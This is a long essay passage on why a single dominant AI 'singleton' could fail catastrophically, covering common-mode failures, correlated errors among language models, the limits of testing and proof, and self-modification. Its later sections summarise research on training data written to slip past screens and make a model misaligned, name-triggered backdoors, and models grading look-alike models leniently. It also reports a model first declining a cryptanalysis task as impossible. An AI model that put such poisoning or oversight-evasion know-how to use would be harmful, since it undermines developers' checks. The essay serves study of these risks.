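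Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several units fail at once from one shared cause. In the CrowdStrike outage, a hospital with three identical servers would have lost all three if each had loaded the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the file.

CrowdStrike had checks, and it released the file relying on tests from that March. SecurityWeek lists the causes the company later identified. The component that approved the file worked from a different set of inputs than the component that had to read it. The reading component had an old fault that made it look for data in the wrong part of memory. No test covered this combination.

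By July 29, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The faulty Falcon update had disabled the machines but not the people who repaired them. If a singleton sent a fatal update to every copy of its mind, there might be nobody left to undo it. To recover, it would need a backup that the update could not reach and a separate system able to restore that backup.

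### What copies have in common

Copies of one AI run the same code. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. The failures look random only because nobody can predict when such an input will arrive. Copies at different sites might receive that input on different days, so the first failure could serve as a warning for the rest. Copies that vote on a single question get no such warning, because they all receive the same input at once.

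The copies also share their training, the process by which an AI learns from examples. If the examples never covered some situation, every copy is equally unprepared for it. Even systems with different training can share bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives a corrupted search index and a shared set of measurements as examples. Five different AIs that read the same broken sensor may all reason correctly and still reach the same false conclusion.

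### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much this matters. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit together, and the rest are independent. If each unit fails with probability p, a majority of three fails with probability of about

βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared part. The second is the majority-vote formula for small p, applied to the independent failures only.

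Suppose p is 0.001. With no shared causes, the majority fails about three times in a million. If 5% of failures are shared, the shared part is 50 in a million and the total is about 53, nearly 18 times the rate with no shared causes. Using five units instead of three would cut the independent part to less than one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 50 in a million. To bring the shared part down to three in a million, the designers would have to reduce β from 5% to 0.3%.

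PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, calls this the most basic model of its kind because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. Real causes often disable only part of it. Engineers also have to estimate β, usually from what the units share, such as design, installation, maintenance and surroundings.

For a singleton made of identical copies, β depends on the type of failure. It could be close to zero for memory bit flips caused by stray particles. It is 1 for a design fault when every copy receives the same input. The formula then reduces to p, and voting achieves nothing. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky make the same distinction for nuclear plants in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, where redundancy protects against physical failures but not against a design fault repeated in every channel.

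### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Design diversity is an attempt to lower β by building units for the same task in different ways. In software, its best-known form is N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works best if programs written independently also fail independently.

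Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in a 1984 experiment, and published the full results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

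The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the task required checking whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, which caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of the same inputs. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent such overlaps, and neither did experience. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes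 as others.

Voting still greatly reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once per million.

The reply was part of a bitter dispute. Avizienis and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process and that properly disciplined N-version programming would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and that these shared failures are what matter. They found no sign that the other study had tested for them.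 They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group with published failure rates.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether failures are independent. A NASA team that included one of their critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes in its abstract that hardware redundancy works largely because parts wear out independently, and that software does not wear out. Stricter methods might still reduce the overlap in failures, but according to Knight and Leveson, nobody had tested this in a controlled comparison at the time of their reply.

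### Why independent teams fail together

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation in 1985. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity. Their idea was that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

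E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, so two teams can't do better than independence on average, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each team's program has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on one in 10,000. This happens even though the teams have not influenced each other, because if one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

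As with any majority vote, adding more teams helps only with inputs that most teams get right.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the chance that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose again that each method has a 10% chance of failing on the 1% of inputs that are hard for it. If the hard inputs are the same for both, the programs fail together 100 times in a million. If the two sets are unrelated, they fail together once in a million, and if the sets don't overlap, they never do. Using different methods can therefore make joint failures rarer than they would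 be if the programs failed independently, which having separate teams use the same method cannot do.

Testing can reduce this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs more alike. If every version goes through the same tests, the faults that remain are those the tests miss, which may be the same in every version.

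### Shared errors among language models

Many competing companies build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a second set, which covered 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models with the same developer or basic architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

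*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. More capable models agreed with each other more, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In a separate test, nine models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. If a singleton built its inspectors much like itself, they might be lenient towards the kinds of mistakes it makes.

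Correlation between errors, written ρ, limits the value of asking many models. If N estimates have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Thirty of their estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of estimates would be worth more than 1.7. Repeated estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes thirty of them worth 1.1. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their joint forecasts were no more accurate than those of one agent alone.

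The correlation varies a great deal with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. A singleton therefore could not measure the independence of two designs once and rely on the result for every purpose.

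An average correlation can also understate the chance that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1% of the questions, or less than one question. They were all wrong on 16, or 3.3%. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model per company. Sixteen questions is a small number, but the case that matters most to a singleton is when all of its systems miss the same problem.

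### Programs written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of students. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Shared failures occurred across languages and companies. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

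Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the method useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Voting mostly protected the system from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did little about the shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Even so, the protection matters, because nobody would know in advance which program was the bad one.

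A larger study reached a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs was correct 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference.

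Programs could also look more diverse than they were. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them reflected the same misconception. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. This is discouraging for a singleton because its most dangerous decisions are likely to involve unusual conditions.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel, but the studies measured different things. Kim and Goel looked at whether models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. It is therefore unclear whether several superintelligences would share more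 or fewer of their errors than today's models do.

### Deliberate diversity and its cost

A defender of the singleton could reply that competition does not guarantee diversity either. Rival developers learn from the same published research, train on much of the same text and copy whatever works. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A singleton could deliberately build different systems, even if they were somewhat worse than the best design, while a company in a race would have little reason to do so. For example, it could base one system on unfashionable principles and keep another away from the usual training data.

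The reply is strong against anyone who assumes that many developers means many designs. Some evidence also suggests that choosing systems carefully works. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a different company or architecture is a poor sign of independence, and recommends measuring how models behave. In the coding study by Nogueira and colleagues, the pair of models whose failures overlapped least achieved 69% of the possible gain from voting among five programs, compared with an average of 44%. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers already look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

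But a singleton would have to measure diversity on problems whose answers it already knew, and the systems might behave differently on an experiment that nobody had tried. It would also write or approve every specification, so if it misunderstood what a system needed to do, ten teams with ten different designs could all build the wrong thing. It would probably also want all its systems to share its goals, since a system with different goals might become a rival, and they would then all share any mistake in those goals. Competing developers can share a misunderstanding too, but none of them has to approve all the others' designs.

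Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind, as in hiring, lending or criminal justice. They conclude that the common objections to this practice fail and that the others are not decisive. They may well be right about hiring, where the employer and most applicants can carry on after a bad decision. Their conclusion is less reassuring for a decision that could destroy everything at once.

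Diversity also has drawbacks, because each new design brings its own faults to find. If each design has a 1% chance of containing a fault that could destroy the whole domain by itself, ten independent designs all in operation have a 9.6% chance of containing at least one such fault. Diversity reduces the risk only if the singleton arranges its systems so that one faulty design cannot do fatal damage alone. Testing ten designs as thoroughly as one would also take about ten times the work, although a singleton might have the resources to do it.

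A weaker design can also outvote a better one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some engineers therefore use diverse programs to detect trouble, without deciding which program is right. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. If the 15 legal models had answered only when they all agreed, they could have been wrong on at most 1.6% of the questions, though they would have left many others unanswered. A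 singleton could apply such a rule to a physics experiment, which can usually wait, but the rule would be harder to apply to an urgent repair, where doing nothing could be fatal.

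## Design faults that stay hidden, and the limits of testing

Comparing two programs exposes a fault only when an input triggers it, and some inputs take years to arrive. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described such a fault in a binary search routine he had written for Java. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the item. Bloch's routine located the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. But the whole numbers it used stopped at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wrapped round to a negative number. The program then tried to read a negative position in the list and crashed. This could happen only in a list of roughly a billion items or more, so programmers used the routine for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

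Bloch had also learned of the same fault in a textbook by Jon Bentley, who had tested his version and proved it correct. The fault went unnoticed there for two decades because nobody in the 1980s had lists long enough to trigger it. Even Bloch's suggested fix for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee, and he had to correct it in 2008.

A dormant fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two identical guidance units running practically the same software as the older Ariane 4. The software converted a number that depended on horizontal speed into a format with a lower maximum. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format, and both units shut down almost simultaneously.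 Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that those three could never grow large enough to matter. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it because it worked well on Ariane 4.

Both programs failed without being changed, one because the lists got longer and the other because the rocket got faster. A singleton that expands for millions of years will keep handling larger quantities, longer distances and older records than its designers tested, so a design that has worked for a thousand years may still contain faults that only growth can trigger. A stagnant singleton would meet fewer new conditions.

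### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the largest value they can't rule out is

p ≈ 3/n

After a thousand trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion years, testers need about three billion unit-years (one copy running for one year) without a failure. A singleton that failed at a rate of once in a billion years would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. To show that it had a 99% chance, testers would need about 300 billion unit-years without a failure.

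Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior information about a system should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give it a 50% chance of lasting as long again. A singleton that had gone a million years without a catastrophe would have about a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years.

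This is much bleaker than the earlier 50% floor, because Littlewood and Strigini's observer gives no weight to the possibility that the system is perfect. So the disagreement is about what one can reasonably believe before testing begins. They think that confidence in very high reliability has to come mostly from these prior beliefs, and that the beliefs are hard to justify. A good record for the design method helps only a little. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and we know nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%.

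Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A system with a thousand such faults would fail about every five years, probably from a different fault each time.

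### Testing many copies at once

Testing many copies in parallel takes less time but more hardware. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it is 114 years. They thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies, but a singleton might be able to run a billion, which would give it three billion years of combined test time in three years.

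A singleton could also speed up the tests if the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system with the same failure requirement receives one input per month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. A singleton's most important decisions might be this infrequent, so it could rehearse them many times in simulation. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. This is easy when the answer is a sorted list, but hard when it is a decision about a physical process that nobody has tried.

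The 3/n formula is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet. Ariane 5's engineers could have tested a billion copies of the guidance unit on Ariane 4's flight path without seeing the failure. The inquiry board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran one, partly because the unit's specification did not include the new flight path. The main simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units.

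Testing more copies does not show how a system behaves under a condition that every test leaves out. If such a condition arises in one year out of a million, and nobody knows how the system will respond, the failure rate could be as high as one in a million per year, whether the singleton has tested a thousand copies or a trillion. The three years of testing on a billion copies would also miss any fault that appears only in the fourth year. Windows 95 had a fault of this sort, which could make a computer hang after 49.7 days of continuous use because a millisecond counter reached its maximum. A thousand computers running for thirty days each would have accumulated 82 years of operation without revealing the fault.

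Design diversity doesn't solve the problem, because testers would have to show that the different designs rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

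### What a proof covers

Formal verification can avoid the impossibly long testing times. The engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every permitted input, including rare ones that no tester would think to try. A proof-checking program can confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

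The method can work very well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test of file-compression software that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. Over a weekend, another AI agent ran the software 105 million times on inputs meant to break it. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. The part that opened archive files, which nobody had verified, could crash on a tiny file whose stated size was enormous. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program needs to run, where the sum of two numbers could exceed the maximum and wrap round, as in Bloch's binary search.

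A program can be proved correct and still be wrong if its specification is too weak. One of the main theorems about the compression software states that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The programmer Hillel Wayne gives a simpler example in his newsletter, Computer Things, of a function that should add one to a number but subtracts one. It is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take and return whole numbers. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green makes the same point about machine-checked proofs in cryptography, where experts often still have to check that the theorem is the right one.

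Verifying the software against its specification might not have saved Ariane 5. According to the inquiry board, the supplier of the guidance units followed a specification that required them to shut down after the kind of error that occurred. That requirement was meant for random hardware faults, which a backup would be unlikely to share. A singleton would have a harder specification to write. It could state precisely that a memory must return what was stored in it, but the requirement to "do nothing that would ruin the domain" depends on facts about the world that the singleton may not know.

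A proof also relies on a model of the machine. Bentley's proof worked for ordinary whole numbers, which have no maximum, but failed for the limited range of numbers a computer can store. Littlewood and Strigini consider this gap between model and machine more fundamental than mistakes in proofs, since better proof techniques can reduce mistakes but can't show that the model matches reality. In other kinds of engineering, designers allow for the gap with a safety margin, such as building a bridge to carry twice the expected load. Software usually has no equivalent, because a single wrong character can do more damage than a heavy load.

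Finally, the checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the disproof exploited a fault in the kernel, the core of the checker, and that Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the fault could have let through any theorem. A separately written checker did not have this fault but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

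Computer Things notes that such faults are much rarer than bad specifications. A proof written in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger two of them. A singleton could also write several checkers and keep each one small enough to examine closely. The danger is greater if it uses an AI to search for anything the checkers will accept, because the search could find a fault in them without anyone intending it.

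### Trusting the tools

Every check of a program depends on other programs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a flaw in one of those programs could survive any inspection of the code. His example was a compiler, which translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Compilers are programs too, so programmers use an existing compiler to build the next one.

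Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserted a backdoor into the program that checks passwords whenever the compiler translated it. The other recognised when the compiler was translating a new compiler and inserted both additions into it. Thompson could then delete both from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but the altered compiler would still insert the additions into every new compiler it built. He concluded that "No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" could protect a user from untrusted code, and that such flaws are harder to find in lower-level programs and in the hardware's built-in code.

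Thompson's flaw was deliberate, and an accidental fault would rarely copy itself so neatly. But a singleton would probably use its existing systems to design, build and inspect the next ones, so an error in those systems could affect both a new design and its inspection. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a defence for compilers. He rebuilt a suspect compiler from its source with the help of a second, independently written compiler, and checked whether the result was identical to the original. A singleton could do the same only if it had kept a tool that did not descend from the suspect one.

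### Training data that looks harmless

Modern AI systems get much of their behaviour from training data, which makes them harder to inspect than ordinary programs. Developers screen this data for harmful content as one of several defences. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence by instructing a Claude model to write data that would pass a screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts to practise against the screen. The researchers never deployed the resulting models.

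Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*, a study of small models, that some poisoned data had little or no effect until they added clean data. One model trained on the poisoned data alone never showed the planted behaviour, a harmless habit of answering in German. When they trained it on the same data mixed with clean data, it answered in German 72% of the time if a particular name appeared in the prompt, and never in the comparison prompts without that name. An auditor would have seen no problem when testing the poisoned data by itself, and would have needed to try the right name to find the behaviour in the finished model.

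In both studies, somebody deliberately looked for harmful data, which nobody would be doing to a singleton with no enemies. The studies show that these faults are possible but don't measure how often they arise by accident. However, a developer who keeps revising a system until it passes a test is also searching, in this case for a version that passes, and may end up with one that suits the test without being safe. Clarke and colleagues' result also suggests that a singleton can't be sure a complete system is sound just because it has approved each part separately.

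### Weaknesses in trusted cryptography

Cryptographers have long looked for hidden flaws in new methods of protecting data by inviting others to break them, and they come to trust a method if nobody succeeds. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model had improved the best known attack on HAWK after about 60 hours of work, effectively halving the strength of its keys. HAWK was only a candidate, so the attack did not affect any system in use.

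On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". People had relied on the affected methods for years without noticing the flaws.

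Few designs receive as much hostile scrutiny as widely used cryptography, so if flaws can survive there, they can probably survive in a singleton's machines, which only the singleton inspects. But stronger AI found those cryptographic flaws, so a superintelligence should be able to find many faults that people would miss. Its own designs would probably be more complex than anything people build, though, and it would have no stronger intelligence to look for the faults it missed. Cryptographic flaws are also an imperfect guide to accidents, because they do no harm until somebody exploits them.

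The search also depended on persistence. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve the best attack on AES, one of the most heavily studied ciphers, it first declined, saying this was impossible. A researcher kept pressing it for new ideas, and within days it found a much faster attack on a weakened version of the cipher. During the work on HAWK, one AI agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A singleton convinced that it was sound might stop looking for faults too early, with nobody outside it to insist that it continue.

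## Mistakes in self-modification

A singleton can fix a fault in its own design only by changing itself, and the change may do more damage than the fault. Self-modification includes any change a system makes to its own code, training or goals, as well as the building of a successor. Besides fixing faults, a singleton might want to think faster, or need to redesign its hardware when some material runs short. In each case the old version decides whether the new one is safe, and no one else reviews the decision.

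### Judging a more capable successor

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because future versions that share a goal are more likely to achieve it. A singleton should therefore want successors with the same goals as its own. But it can't check a smarter successor by working out everything the successor would do, because a system that could predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015.

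A superintelligence that can't predict a successor's individual actions could still predict something more general about them. A weak chess player, for example, can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. That prediction rests on the grandmaster's past games, however, and a new successor has none. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, suggest that a self-improving AI would probably use formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a successor's code. A proof can cover every action the successor might take without listing them.

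### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this approach in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", whose important properties repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference such as standard set theory. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but finds proofs faster. The agent can't foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that T will have proved each of them safe. To conclude that they really will be safe, it needs a further premise for every statement φ about safety:

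if T proves φ, then φ is true

Anyone who trusts T will accept this premise, but the agent accepts only what T proves. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove this premise for a statement φ, then T can also prove φ itself. The agent could therefore rely on the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could prove the action safe without the successor. And if T proved the premise for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

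When φ is "0 = 1", which is false, the premise amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, meaning that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite, such as running the same program on a faster chip.

Adding the premise to T as an extra axiom makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that somebody will press it later still. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons like this at every step and never presses the button. An agent that can't trust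 its later self avoids the paradox, because it can't justify waiting.

A superintelligence could also destroy itself because it trusts its own future actions too little. *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems in the field, observes that most logical agents with a strong safety requirement want to destroy themselves. An agent that can't prove its future actions are safe may still be able to prove that a destroyed machine takes no actions.

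### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way to avoid this problem is for each version to use a weaker formal system than the last. Suppose T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and each later system adds the same axiom about the one before it. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆. But it can justify only seven rewrites before it reaches T₀, and Fallenstein and Soares don't find this satisfactory.

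Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite sequence of systems in which each one can trust the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. The trust extends only to statements for which a computer could check each separate case. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" can be such a statement, because a computer with an exact, computable model of the world could check the claim for any given period. Fallenstein and Soares call these solutions partial, and a singleton would still need the model.

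Other work replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. In the long run, its present beliefs match what it expects to believe later, so it doesn't expect its future self to be wrong in any particular direction. But the reasoner can't always defer to its exact future beliefs. For example, a sentence might state that the reasoner's future self will give that same sentence a probability below one half. If the reasoner learned that its future self would give it 60%, it would know the sentence was false and should not defer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore gives the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. These guarantees hold in the limit of long reasoning and concern the accuracy of beliefs, so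 they don't certify any particular upgrade.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They assume that the world responds only to an agent's behaviour and never punishes it for how it thinks. Under these assumptions, an agent that can choose the best plan covering every situation never needs to modify itself, because some plan without self-modification leads to the same behaviour. But such an agent has to work out its whole future in one calculation, which sidesteps the Vingean principle. For a more realistic agent that makes one decision at a time, their first theorem needs what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

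*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lowers the standard further by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This is close to how people trust new software. Engineers upgrade computers all the time without proof, so one could object that the Löbian obstacle matters only to an agent that insists on proof. The objection is fair for a few upgrades that somebody can reverse, but it is weaker for a singleton that plans a billion of them, because ordinary testing can't show that each upgrade has a small enough chance of being fatal.

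### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber 2003), which predates this debate, describes the best-known design for a system that requires proof before it modifies itself. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary method for interacting with its environment and a second routine that searches for proofs. When this routine proves that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is, the program makes the rewrite.

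The rule accounts for the possibility of a better rewrite later. If the machine leaves itself alone, it keeps searching, and the value of waiting includes the chance that it finds one. A proof that the rewrite beats waiting therefore also proves that it beats holding out for a later one. The machine need not calculate either value exactly. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save much more time than the change takes.

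All this depends on axioms that Schmidhuber's machine has from the start. They describe how its hardware works, what resources its actions use, which events count as rewards, how the environment may respond, the rules of probability, the machine's initial state and its overall goal. Schmidhuber also assumes that these axioms don't contradict one another. If they leave out a danger in the environment, the machine can validly prove that a rewrite is beneficial and then be destroyed as a result. If they misstate the goal, it can prove that a ruinous change is an improvement. Since the proof concerns expected utility, the machine could also correctly approve a rewrite with a 1% chance of destroying it if the likely gains were large enough.

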